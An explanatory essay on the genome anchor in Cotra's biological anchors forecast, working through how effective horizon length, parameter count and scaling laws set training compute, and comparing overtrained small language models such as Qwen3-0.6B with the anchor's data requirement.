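# Horizon Length or Token Count: What Drives Training Compute in the Genome Anchor

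## How the genome anchor turns a parameter count into training compute

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the number of operations a human brain performs by adulthood, that forecasters use to estimate how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system. The best-known set comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI (TAI) is a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to estimate the year a developer might first be able to afford the computation to train one.

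Cotra estimated separately how much computation the training would take with 2020 architectures and algorithms, and when somebody could pay for that much. The genome anchor belongs to the first estimate, so all its FLOP figures refer to 2020 algorithms. A FLOP is one floating-point operation (a single addition or multiplication), and 1e16 means a 1 followed by 16 zeros. On affordability, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra came close on hardware prices and company spending, but she had algorithms improving by about 30% a year when the real figure was nearer 200%. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the work, she called the estimates "very much in flux".

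She offered six hypotheses for the compute requirement. Two estimate the total directly. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32 and, after adjustments, gives a median of about 1e28 FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons and gives about 1e41 FLOP. The other four calculate the total from several components. Under the three "neural network" hypotheses, a transformative model would look like an existing network scaled up to a brain's computing power. The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing power but gives the model far fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), about as many as the human genome has bytes.

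### The formula

For the neural network and genome hypotheses Cotra uses one expression:

$$\text{Training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the model performs per unit of experience, H is the amount of experience in one training example, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples, where P is the parameter count.

The unit of experience is the subjective second, the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For text this is about three tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Cotra therefore counts the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as about 100 billion subjective seconds, or some 3,000 years of reading. The calculation doesn't depend on clock time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes her example of a model that has a thousand times a brain's computing power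 but also reads a thousand times faster than a person, so it uses as many FLOP per subjective second as the person does. Cotra centres F on 1e16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the designs of 2020 may be less efficient than evolved ones.

The effective horizon length, H, is harder to pin down. It is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made during training improved the model or made it worse. When a model learns to predict the next token, the text supplies the answer immediately, so H is one token, or a third of a subjective second. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, Epoch AI suggests that H is the length of the sentence. As an example of a very long horizon, Cotra imagines a model that spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a human overseer judges the result.

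A data point is a stretch of experience that ends in usable feedback, so it can be a single token or an episode lasting years. If the feedback arrives only after months or years, the episode is a long-horizon data point. At three tokens per second, a five-year episode holds nearly 500 million tokens' worth of experience, but it counts as only one data point in the formula.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, points out that a million tries at a task that takes an hour require far more compute than a million tries at a task that takes a second. He adds that the technical reviewers of the draft found this part of the analysis the most contentious. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

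Part of the trouble is that the definition of H suits a model that trains on one transformative task from start to finish, so that the training and the task have the same horizon. Developers now train language models in stages. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives the long initial stage of next-token prediction (pretraining) a horizon of 1, while the later stage, in which the model learns from human ratings of its answers, arguably has a longer one. The paper proposes estimating the compute for each stage separately. If a model spends nearly all its training on next-token prediction and then does work that takes a person a week, it is unclear whether its H is a third of a second or a week, and much of the dispute over the genome anchor is about which to use.

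The formula also makes the strong assumption that the number of data points depends only on P. A model of a given size therefore needs the same number of examples whether each one is a token or a five-year episode, so the subjective time in the whole run grows in proportion to H.

The formula has no term for the computation needed to run the environment in which long episodes take place, such as a simulated world or a game. In a passage quoted by a commenter under *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra explains that she left this out because she expects running the model to take much more computation than running its environment. That is clearly true for text, but she is less sure about rich physical simulations, for which the formula's estimate could be too low.

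### Two other meanings of "horizon"

Researchers also use "horizon" for two quantities unrelated to H as defined above, so it is easy to mistake a value of one for a value of another.

Reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a model on rewards, usually give less weight to rewards that are further off. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every time step of delay, so rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away have little effect. This distance, called the discount horizon, is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The programmer chooses it, and it may be much shorter or longer than the experience needed to tell a good change from a bad one. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses a study of the discount horizon and relates it to Cotra's horizon length, which multiplies the data requirement.

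The other is the task time horizon of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a model's horizon at success rate p is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model succeeds with probability p. One of the researchers behind the measure cautions in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) against reading it as the length of time an AI can work on its own, since it counts human labour. He also puts the growth in these horizons at about sixfold over nine months. A task time horizon measures a finished model's ability, not how long feedback took to arrive during training. A model could reach a horizon of several hours after training mostly on one-token data points. Whether models do so is an empirical question that bears directly on the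 genome anchor.

### Where K and α come from

Larger models need more examples. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites bounds from statistical learning theory that suggest data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. Cotra based her scaling law mainly on the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws relating a language model's error to its size, data and compute. Cotra gives K and α each a probability distribution, and uses K = 1700 and α = 0.8 in a worked example.

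Cotra's example is a hypothetical model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a horizon of one subjective hour, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and at least 3e9 parameters, and arrives at 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. The report's line of arithmetic has 1e11 where the parameter count should be, but only 3e9 gives her answer. K and α determine how many games the model must train on, which for 3e9 parameters is about 6.5e10 hour-long games, or roughly 22 per parameter.

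An exponent below 1 means that data points per parameter fall as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should put most of it into a bigger model and only a modest share into more data. GPT-3 fits this conclusion, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or under two tokens per parameter. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They varied model size and data together under fixed compute budgets and found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter giving the lowest error. People often call this compute-optimal ratio the Chinchilla ratio, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it. In the formula, α becomes 1 and K becomes 20.

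How much the correction matters depends on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Data points per parameter, K = 1700 and α = 0.8 | Data points per parameter, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5e8 (genome anchor) | 28 | 20 |
| 1.75e11 (GPT-3) | 10 | 20 |
| 3e14 (neural network anchors) | 2 | 20 |

The 2020 scaling law and the newer result give the same data requirement at about 4e9 parameters. For a network with as many parameters as the neural network anchors assume, the newer result raises the requirement tenfold. At genome size it makes little difference, lowering the requirement from 21 billion data points to 15 billion. The correction to the 2020 scaling law is therefore not a good reason to object to the genome anchor.

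The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the compute needed to reach a given error on next-token prediction, but it sets no minimum for learning a skill. Developers who want a small model that takes little compute to run often train it on far more tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. Nobody measured the ratio on episodes lasting years. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the compute requirement in reinforcement learning still follows a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, and that the multiplier in front varies a lot between environments. The power law gives some support to the shape of the formula outside text. The fits have no settled theory behind them. According to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, nobody yet knows what determines the exponent that links a language model's error to its quantity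 of data.

### The genome anchor's numbers

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes, or 7.5e8 bytes. Cotra centres her estimate of the parameter count on one parameter per byte, with an uncertainty of about a factor of a thousand either way. She doesn't adjust this centre, though she notes that a more careful treatment would account for how well human-made architectures compare with the genome and what fraction of the genome concerns the brain. The intuition is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible large brains, and human researchers might be able to do the same.

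Cotra uses the same F, 1e16, and the same scaling behaviour as in the neural network hypotheses. H ranges from about 3e7 to 1e9 subjective seconds (one to 32 subjective years). Its distribution is log-uniform, so every doubling within the range is equally likely, and its median is about 1.7e8 seconds, a little over five years. The median training requirement is about 3e33 FLOP, and Cotra gives the genome anchor a weight of 10% among the six hypotheses.

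Dividing the median training compute of 3e33 FLOP by 1e16 FLOP per subjective second gives 3e17 subjective seconds, or about ten billion years of experience. Dividing that by the five-year horizon gives about 1.7e9 data points, a little over two per parameter.

This does not match the worked example. With K = 1700 and α = 0.8, a model with 7.5e8 parameters needs about 28 data points per parameter and nearly 4e34 FLOP in total, about twelve times Cotra's median. She does not comment on the difference, and in a separate calculation about a genome-sized model she assumes "about one" data point per parameter, which is lower still.

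The same K and α also overshoot her medians for the neural network hypotheses, by a factor of about 20 for short horizons, 7 for medium ones and 2 for long ones. Some of the overshoot seems to come from imprecise medians. Successive horizon ranges differ by a factor of 1,000, so their medians should too, but hers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and those in Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report by only about 300. The rest probably comes from her sampling K and α from distributions, since the pair in the video-game example may lie above the centre of what she sampled. A K of about 140 would reproduce the genome median.

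A factor of ten either way matters little to the question of horizon length. If H were one subjective second and everything else stayed the same, the requirement would drop from 3e33 FLOP to between 2e25 (two data points per parameter) and 2e26 (28 per parameter). Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train. Shortening the horizon to one second therefore reduces the requirement from about nine orders of magnitude above PaLM's, which no developer could afford, to one or two orders above it.

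### Why the genome anchor has only a long version

Cotra gives three versions of the neural network hypothesis, which differ only in H, and one version of the genome anchor. All times in the table are subjective.

| Hypothesis | Parameters | Range of H | Middle of the range | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short | 3e14 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
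| Neural network, medium | 3e14 | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long | 3e14 | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Genome anchor | 7.5e8 | 1 to 32 years | 5 years | 3e33 | 10% |

Versions of these figures differ. Cotra's text starts the long-horizon range at 8.8 hours, but she also says the range is centered on one year and spans three orders of magnitude, which would put its start at 1.7 weeks, as Epoch AI has it. Epoch AI also lists medians of 1e32 for the short-horizon version, 1e37 for the long-horizon version and 1e33 for the genome anchor. It reverses Cotra's weights for the short and long horizons, giving 15% to short and 20% to long.

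In the table, the genome anchor has the longest typical horizon of the four but takes only a tenth of the training compute of the medium neural network version, because it has about 400,000 times fewer parameters and so needs far fewer examples. Shortening its horizon to match the short version would give about 5e26 FLOP at the median's two data points per parameter, well below every other neural-network-style estimate in the report.

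Cotra does not pair the genome anchor with a short horizon because the reason for using the genome is also the reason for the long horizon. For this anchor, Cotra assumes that a transformative model must have some ability that natural selection optimised, with the ability to learn new skills from little data as the leading candidate, and that training would have to find it roughly as evolution did. Evolution selected genomes only by whether their bearers grew up and reproduced, so feedback came about once per generation. Epoch AI says there is no short version because the training process resembles evolution, signals about a genome's fitness are sparse, and the anchor makes sense only with long horizons. The upper limit of 32 years is simply longer than people in the ancestral environment needed to grow up and have children. For neural networks, Cotra included short and medium versions because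 clever training might shorten the horizon, but the genome anchor has no equivalent.

P and H therefore have to be used together. Someone who keeps the 7.5e8 parameters but changes the horizon to one token is no longer using the genome anchor, because they have dropped the evolutionary argument for 7.5e8. They need some other reason to think that so few parameters would be enough.

### Two readings of the anchor

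It matters a good deal what the 7.5e8 is a count of. Cotra sets out two possibilities and has different opinions of them.

On the compact-architecture reading, researchers would build a model with about 7.5e8 parameters that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and they would succeed within two to five years of trying. Cotra is quite sceptical. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and this one would perform millions. Designers would have to cut a normal network's parameter count by a factor of more than a million, which she thinks means putting much more specific knowledge into the design, closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning. If it were easy to get impressive results that way with few data points per parameter, researchers would already be doing it, since it would save so much compute. Even if they found such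 an architecture, nobody knows whether gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step, could search it effectively. The search might need far more data per parameter than today's networks do.

On the data-bound reading, the model is an ordinary neural network with about 3e14 parameters, and the genome limits how many of its training examples must be long. Short examples are enough for most of what the network learns. The part that evolution shaped over whole lifetimes is small because it must fit in a 750-megabyte genome, so the number of long-horizon data points scales with 7.5e8 instead of with the network's size. Cotra regards this as one version of a broader view, in which a small share of long examples accounts for most of the training compute.

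On her figures, a network with 3e14 parameters and K = 1700 needs about 7e14 data points in all. The genome anchor's median implies that 1.7e9 of these are long, or about one in 400,000. If each of the remaining examples lasted 32 seconds, the short examples would total about 2e16 subjective seconds and the long ones 3e17, so the long ones would use more than 90% of the compute. Halving the length of the short examples would therefore save very little, whereas reducing the number or length of the long ones would cut total compute almost proportionally.

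A language model with 7.5e8 parameters has the parameter count of the compact architecture but far less computing power. At about two FLOP per parameter per token and three tokens per subjective second, it performs about 5e9 FLOP per subjective second, roughly two million times less than F. Under the data-bound reading, this model's size is irrelevant, because 7.5e8 measures an amount of long experience and the model being trained is several hundred thousand times bigger. The relevant evidence for that reading would be how many long episodes a large model needs before it can do long tasks.

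Cotra raises one objection to both. Mouse genomes are essentially the same size as ours, so the anchor implies that training a mouse-like learner would take no more examples than training a human-like one. She estimates that it would cost about $2.25 million to train a model that runs on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and learns new games from hour-long data points, with one data point for each of its 7.5e8 parameters. Developers could easily have afforded that in 2020, but no such model existed despite various attempts, which she counts as "substantial evidence" against the hypothesis.

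The objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes one data point per parameter. At 28 data points per parameter, the number her own K and α give, the same run costs about $75 million, so the absence of such a model in 2020 is much less surprising. The objection still has some force, because $75 million is less than the $200 million she estimates for a conventional network on the same task.

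She finds the data-bound reading more compelling, and her 10% is based mostly on it. But she remains "somewhat skeptical on net" and does not think the genome deserves special status among ways of estimating the share of long examples.

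## Small language models' token counts set against the genome anchor's data requirement

Several developers now train language models with 0.1 to 3 billion parameters, a range that includes the genome anchor's 7.5e8, and some of these models are trained on trillions of tokens. At the compute-optimal ratio, a model with 7.5e8 parameters would get about 15 billion. Developers exceed that ratio more to make models cheaper to run than because the models need the data. Whether the extra tokens bring such models close to the anchor's data requirement depends on how much subjective time the tokens represent.

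### Why developers overtrain small models

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token. Inference, which means running the trained model for users, takes about 2N FLOP per token read or written. The developer pays for training once but pays for inference as long as the model stays in service. A smaller model can often reach the same loss (average error in predicting the next token) by training on more text, and with enough use, the savings on inference exceed the cost of the extra training.

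*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) fixes a loss and an expected number of inference tokens, then searches for the parameter count and training token count that minimise the total FLOP or dollar cost of training and inference. In one case, the starting point is a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters and 27.4 billion training tokens, to which users will send 175 million requests, or about 50 billion tokens. If the developer counts only FLOP, the best replacement has about 633 million parameters and 46.8 billion training tokens, and it uses 9% fewer FLOP in total. (The paper's table has 6.33 million, but only 633 million gives the FLOP total beside it.) If the developer counts dollars, the best replacement has 327 million parameters and 152 billion training tokens, about 465 per parameter, and it halves the total cost. The dollar calculation favours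 small models more strongly because it assumes that chips run at about 1% of peak speed when generating text one token at a time, compared with 50% in training.

Developers quickly moved toward training on more tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on under two tokens per parameter in 2020. The token counts that Sardana and colleagues cite work out to about 140 per parameter for Meta's LLaMA 7B, 290 for Llama 2 7B and 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. These ratios partly reflect how much traffic a developer expects, so they don't show how many data points a model needs.

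### What the extra tokens buy

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They described the loss as a sum of three parts:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

E is the error no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second part of the error depends on the number of parameters, N, and the third on the number of training tokens, D. Extra tokens shrink only the third part, so with more training the error of a fixed-size model falls toward $E + A/N^{a}$ but never below it.

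The researchers fitted this formula to small runs and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the fitted runs together. The measured loss came within 0.7% of the prediction. With the coefficients they published for that fit, one can calculate what the extra tokens achieved and what else the developer could have done:

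| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss on the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, compute-optimal data | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 20 | 2.80 |
| Overtrained | 1.4 billion | 900 billion | 640 | 2.54 |
| Same loss as the overtrained run | 4.3 billion | 87 billion | 20 | 2.54 |
| Same training compute as the overtrained run | 7.9 billion | 158 billion | 20 | 2.44 |

Training on thirty-two times as many tokens lowers the loss by 0.25, so the model gives the correct next token about 29% more probability on average. Gadre and colleagues also fitted a curve from loss to average error on 17 short tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions. On that curve, the error falls from about 56% to 50%. A model with 4.3 billion parameters would reach the same loss with under a third of the training compute, but it would cost three times as much to run, so a developer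 with many users may prefer the smaller, overtrained model. On this fit, a model with 1.4 billion parameters can't get below a loss of about 2.38, however much text it trains on. A model with 11 billion parameters reaches that loss at 20 tokens per parameter.

These figures come from tests on text from a different collection than the one the model trained on. On text from its own training collection, the overtrained model did 15% better than predicted. The researchers suspect that its many training tokens included near-duplicates of the test text.

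Sardana and colleagues went further into the overtrained range. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text, and trained the smallest size on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Its loss was still falling at that point, though each further gain took many more tokens than the one before. This was evidence against Harm de Vries's 2023 suggestion that a model below a critical size can't match a compute-optimal one, however many tokens it trains on. The loss could still reach a floor like the one in the formula at more tokens per parameter.

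Sardana and colleagues trained models of 749 million parameters, almost exactly the genome anchor's P, on up to 500 tokens per parameter. In their fit to all the runs, going from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter lowers the loss at this size by about 0.27. The coefficients from the Chinchilla study, whose runs rarely went beyond 100 tokens per parameter, would predict 0.32. The older coefficients therefore overstate the benefit of a long run, and Sardana and colleagues found that their curves became flatter each time they included longer runs in the fit.

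For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the same fit gives a further drop of about 0.17 between 500 and 60,000 tokens per parameter, and only 0.08 more with unlimited text. That is a long extrapolation, and none of the curves matched the smallest model's longest runs well. If it is roughly right, though, a model of this size trained on tens of trillions of tokens has learned most of what text of the same kind could teach it.

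Overtraining also affects the anchor's arithmetic. Cotra doubted the compact-architecture reading partly because such a model might have to train much closer to convergence, the point where more data stops helping. Small language models already train that way. The compute-optimal ratio applies when the developer is free to choose the number of parameters, but a designer limited to 7.5e8 parameters can only lower the loss by adding data. If long episodes behaved like tokens, and the model needed 640 of them per parameter instead of the 2.3 that Cotra's median implies, the anchor's data requirement would rise about 280-fold. Whether episodes lasting years do behave like tokens is unknown, so this calculation is better treated as a reason to distrust the low figure than as an estimate of the right one.

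### Token counts as subjective time

Among models of about genome size, the smallest Qwen3 model has the highest ratio of training tokens to parameters, at about 60,000. Qwen3 is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the family went through the same three stages of pretraining, with over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion with a higher share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, and finally hundreds of billions in long documents. The ratio is so high because Alibaba used the same total, roughly 36 trillion tokens, even for the smallest model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters.

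Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, made the choice more deliberately. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes overtraining a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens, adjusting the mixture of web text, mathematics, code and instructions after each stage based on the model's performance.

The table below sets these two beside the longest runs from the overtraining studies. The models marked MPT (after the architecture) are from Sardana and colleagues, and Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of the RedPajama model (named after its training text). Dividing each token count by three gives subjective seconds, and the last column shows how many times larger that figure would have to be to reach the genome anchor's median of 3e17.

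| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Subjective seconds | Factor short of 3e17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.2e13 | 25,000 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | 3.7e12 | 80,000 |
| MPT, smallest | 0.15 billion | 1.5 trillion | 10,000 | 5e11 | 600,000 |
| MPT, largest overtrained | 2.46 billion | 1.2 trillion | 500 | 4e11 | 700,000 |
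| RedPajama | 1.4 billion | 0.9 trillion | 640 | 3e11 | 1,000,000 |
| MPT, genome-sized | 0.75 billion | 0.37 trillion | 500 | 1.2e11 | 2,400,000 |

Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 380,000 years of reading at three tokens per second, against the genome anchor's ten billion years of experience. The choice of rate matters little here. Cotra also describes a typical reader as reading three or four words a second, in a passage Epoch AI quotes. That is between four and five tokens, since a word is usually a little more than one token. At that rate the same text would take less time to read, so the gap for Qwen3-0.6B would widen from a factor of 25,000 to around 40,000.

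In next-token prediction every token is a data point, so Qwen3-0.6B trained on 3.6e13 data points. The genome anchor's median implies only 1.7e9, each one a five-year episode. The small model therefore had about 21,000 times as many data points as the anchor's median implies, but only about 1/25,000 as much experience.

In Cotra's formula, short data points can't substitute for long ones, so even thousands of surplus tokens per parameter don't reduce the number of long episodes required. People who think small language models undermine the anchor and people who think they leave it untested disagree about whether the formula is right about this, and token counts alone can't settle the disagreement.

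### The longest horizon each budget would cover

A more forgiving comparison drops the five-year horizon and takes the rest of the formula at face value. Suppose that a developer could have divided the same amount of experience into episodes of equal length, with exactly as many episodes as a model of that size needs. With k for the number of data points needed per parameter, the length of each episode is

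$$H_{\max} = \frac{D}{3kP}$$

The numerator divided by three is the total experience in subjective seconds, and kP is the number of episodes. Only the ratio of tokens to parameters matters, so a model with few parameters and many tokens does best. The calculation below uses k = 2.3, which Cotra's median implies, and k = 28, which follows from K = 1700 and α = 0.8 at genome size.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Longest horizon, k = 2.3 | Longest horizon, k = 28 |
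|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60,000 | 2.4 hours | 12 minutes |
| MPT, smallest | 10,000 | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| SmolLM2 | 6,500 | 16 minutes | 77 seconds |
| RedPajama | 640 | 93 seconds | 8 seconds |
| MPT, genome-sized | 500 | 72 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Any compute-optimal model | 20 | 3 seconds | under one token |

One subjective year, the lower end of the genome anchor's range, is about 3,600 times longer than the 2.4 hours that Qwen3-0.6B's tokens would cover, and about 44,000 times longer than 12 minutes. Covering one-year episodes at the lower value of k would take about 220 million tokens per parameter, or about 1.3e17 tokens for a model of this size.

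On Cotra's scale, 12 minutes is a short horizon and 2.4 hours is in the lower part of the medium range. Today's small models are therefore trained on enough tokens for the horizons she considered for ordinary neural networks, provided that a model with under a billion parameters could do the work at all.

The developers gave these models feedback after every token, not after 2.4-hour episodes. The closest equivalent to an episode is the length of text that the model processes at once. For Qwen3 that was 4,096 tokens in the first two stages, or 23 minutes of reading, and 32,768 tokens in the last, or about three hours. Within those limits the model can learn patterns that stretch across a document. Cotra gives the example of characters' names and descriptions, which have to stay consistent over a novel. A three-hour window is still about 15,000 times shorter than a five-year episode, and it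 adds context without delaying the feedback.

### The missing computing power

These models match the anchor only in parameter count. A language model with one billion parameters performs about 6e9 FLOP per subjective second, about 1.7 million times less than the anchor's F of 1e16. For Qwen3-0.6B, the factor is nearly 3 million.

That works out at six FLOP per parameter, which is quite ordinary. Cotra expected a neural network running at human speed to perform 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, whereas the anchor requires about 13 million. Two obvious changes would bring a language model up to 1e16 FLOP per second, but neither makes the comparison work.

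A developer could add parameters, but at six FLOP each it would take about 1.7e15 of them, and the model would no longer match in P. The developer could instead run the small model more often, since, as Cotra notes, researchers control the number of passes per second and it is not a fixed property of a network. A model with one billion parameters would have to process about five million tokens for every second of a person's time. This is very different from reading text at human speed, and none of the training runs in the tables use a model in a similar way.

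Small language models fall well short of even a small animal's brain in computing power. Cotra puts a mouse's brain at about 1e12 FLOP per second and thinks it plausible that models much smaller than that can't learn complex new behaviours at all. Even her hypothetical video-game learner uses 17 times the computing power and has 3 times the parameters of a language model with one billion parameters.

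This limits what one can conclude from the performance of such models. If a language model with 0.6 billion parameters fails at a task that takes a person a week, the failure is very weak evidence about horizon length, because the model trained only on one-token data points and also has millions of times less computing power than the anchor assumes. A success would be much more informative, because the model would have managed the task despite both limitations. Even then, it would be evidence against the need for long horizons only for similar tasks. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the length of the training episodes while keeping the model the same, or compare much larger models that also trained mainly on next-token prediction.

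Training Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3e23 FLOP, roughly 20 billion times less than the genome anchor's median. Most of that gap comes from the difference in F.

If data is the limiting factor in the genome anchor, a small model's size is irrelevant, and even a much larger model trained only on next-token prediction has had none of the long episodes that the anchor counts.

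## The view that short-horizon training makes the multiplier too large

Some researchers think a model may need very few long episodes to become good at long tasks. Cotra's 2020 report describes this view as one way to average the horizon over a training run that teaches some skills over seconds and others over years. On this view, almost all the difficulty and expense of training lies in generative modelling, where a model learns to predict what it will see next and gets feedback on every token. Learning to predict gives the model concepts it can use in many other skills, so a short further stage of training on a particular task, called fine-tuning, is enough to bring it to human level. The effective horizon of the whole run therefore stays close to one token, even if the finished model works on projects that last months.

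Several researchers told Cotra they found it plausible that learning to "predict what will happen next" would take most of the compute used in training, which is partly why she gave the short-horizon neural network hypothesis 20%. She began the project more sympathetic to the opposite view, that long episodes take most of the compute, and ended it very uncertain. She thought differing intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

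### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra assumes a long horizon by default, because evolution took about a generation to show whether a change to a brain was an improvement. She then gives six reasons why developers might not have to wait so long.

One reason short-horizon training might be enough is that people can judge a model's early steps. Small children mostly want approval now, and adults give it for homework and tooth-brushing, which benefit them years later. Similarly, human raters could reward a model for behaviour they expect to turn out well, or the model could imitate recordings of experts. This saves the most compute if predicting what people approve of takes far fewer parameters than acting in ways they approve of. The developer could then train a small reward model on a little human feedback and use it as often as needed to train the large model. All of this depends on the raters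 knowing which immediate behaviour leads to good results later.

Long-horizon decisions may also break down into short pieces of reasoning. Someone who sells a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of steps. For example, the offer is good because the company isn't worth more, and it isn't worth more because attracting more users would be hard. A model could learn to take such steps, chain many of them together, and then learn to produce the conclusion of that slow process directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games on the same principle. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its network would have picked, and the network then learned to imitate the search.

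Some skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size would eventually solve problems of any size, since the rules of arithmetic are the most natural way to do well on all of them. People's skills seem to have carried over in this way too. They plan for outcomes more than a generation away, although natural selection never gave feedback over periods that long.

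A behaviour can also take a long time to play out and still be very simple. Cotra imagines an agent that has to learn to control a complicated body and then has to discover that walking left for 10,000 time steps earns a reward. Learning to walk takes many examples with a horizon of about one step. Learning which way to walk takes a few examples with a horizon of 10,000. If there are N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is

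$$H = \frac{N \times 1 + M \times 10^4}{N + M}$$

With a million short examples and 100 long ones, H is about two steps. Cotra's real-world example is OpenAI's system for the strategy game Dota 2, which beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes in games that, by her figure, last about 20. Its fast combat play made up for mediocre strategy. The two minutes look like a discount horizon, so they are only indirect evidence about H. Cotra also suggests that the small size of the human genome may be a sign that there isn't much to learn over horizons of years. The data-bound reading of the genome anchor uses this reasoning and still gives 3e33 FLOP.

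The remaining two reasons concern the work itself. Some valuable jobs come in short episodes. A venture capitalist studies a company, decides whether to invest, then moves on to the next. Parts of law, medicine and IT support are similar. In other jobs the results take years to appear, but the agent acts only at the beginning. A developer would then have to simulate the rest of the episode without running the model. This saves computation if the simulation itself needs little, as Cotra's formula already assumes.

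Cotra thought that, for these reasons, the horizon could plausibly be two or three orders of magnitude shorter, falling from months to hours or days. She was less confident that it could fall to seconds or minutes, a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude. She also expected developers to need years to build up the infrastructure and know-how to exploit these possibilities fully, so she found a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

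Her simple model of partial transfer shows how much transfer the short-horizon view needs. In the model, a fraction q of the data points last one second, a fraction q of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on in tenfold steps up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years with q = 0.2 and 15 minutes with q = 0.8. By the same arithmetic, it is nine seconds with q = 0.9 and about two seconds with q = 0.95. At q = 0.9, the number of examples falls tenfold each time their length increases tenfold, so every timescale takes about the same amount of compute. For short examples to account for most of the compute, tasks that are ten times longer must need fewer than a tenth as many examples, all the way up the scale.

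### A long stage at negligible cost

A few months after Cotra's draft came out, Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both thought closely about it, discussed the horizon online. Shah, an AI safety researcher, had talked it over with Cotra. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the average horizon can be short even when training includes a good deal of long-horizon work. A developer could combine next-token prediction with some episodes in which the model makes plans and carries them out over days. Shah agreed. He had made a similar argument to Cotra, in which the developer does most of the training unsupervised (the model learns from raw text, without human labels or ratings) and then fine-tunes the model on the long-horizon task with negligible compute. He called this an important reason for the weight he put on short horizons,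 and he believed it had mattered to Cotra as well.

Kokotajlo thought that people learn in much the same way. He was also impressed by how much GPT-3, a very small model trained on a very short horizon, had learned from text alone. He gave short horizons a weight of 50%, medium 20% and long 10%, whereas Shah gave them 30%, 40% and 10%. When Shah put all his weight on short horizons, his median date for transformative AI moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. The same change gave Kokotajlo a median of 2031. Each had altered other parameters of the model too.

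Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed about whether the horizon belongs to the training run or to the task. Kokotajlo read Cotra's definition as the amount of experience per training example, which made GPT-3's horizon very short. Shah agreed that the definition supports this reading but thought the useful concept had to describe the task. A forecaster would want different dates for a model that summarises documents and a model that works as a personal assistant, even if both had the same pretraining, and H is the only term in the formula that could account for the difference. If H is the horizon of the pretraining run, the forecaster needs another way to represent difficulty, because the scaling laws come from easy tasks.

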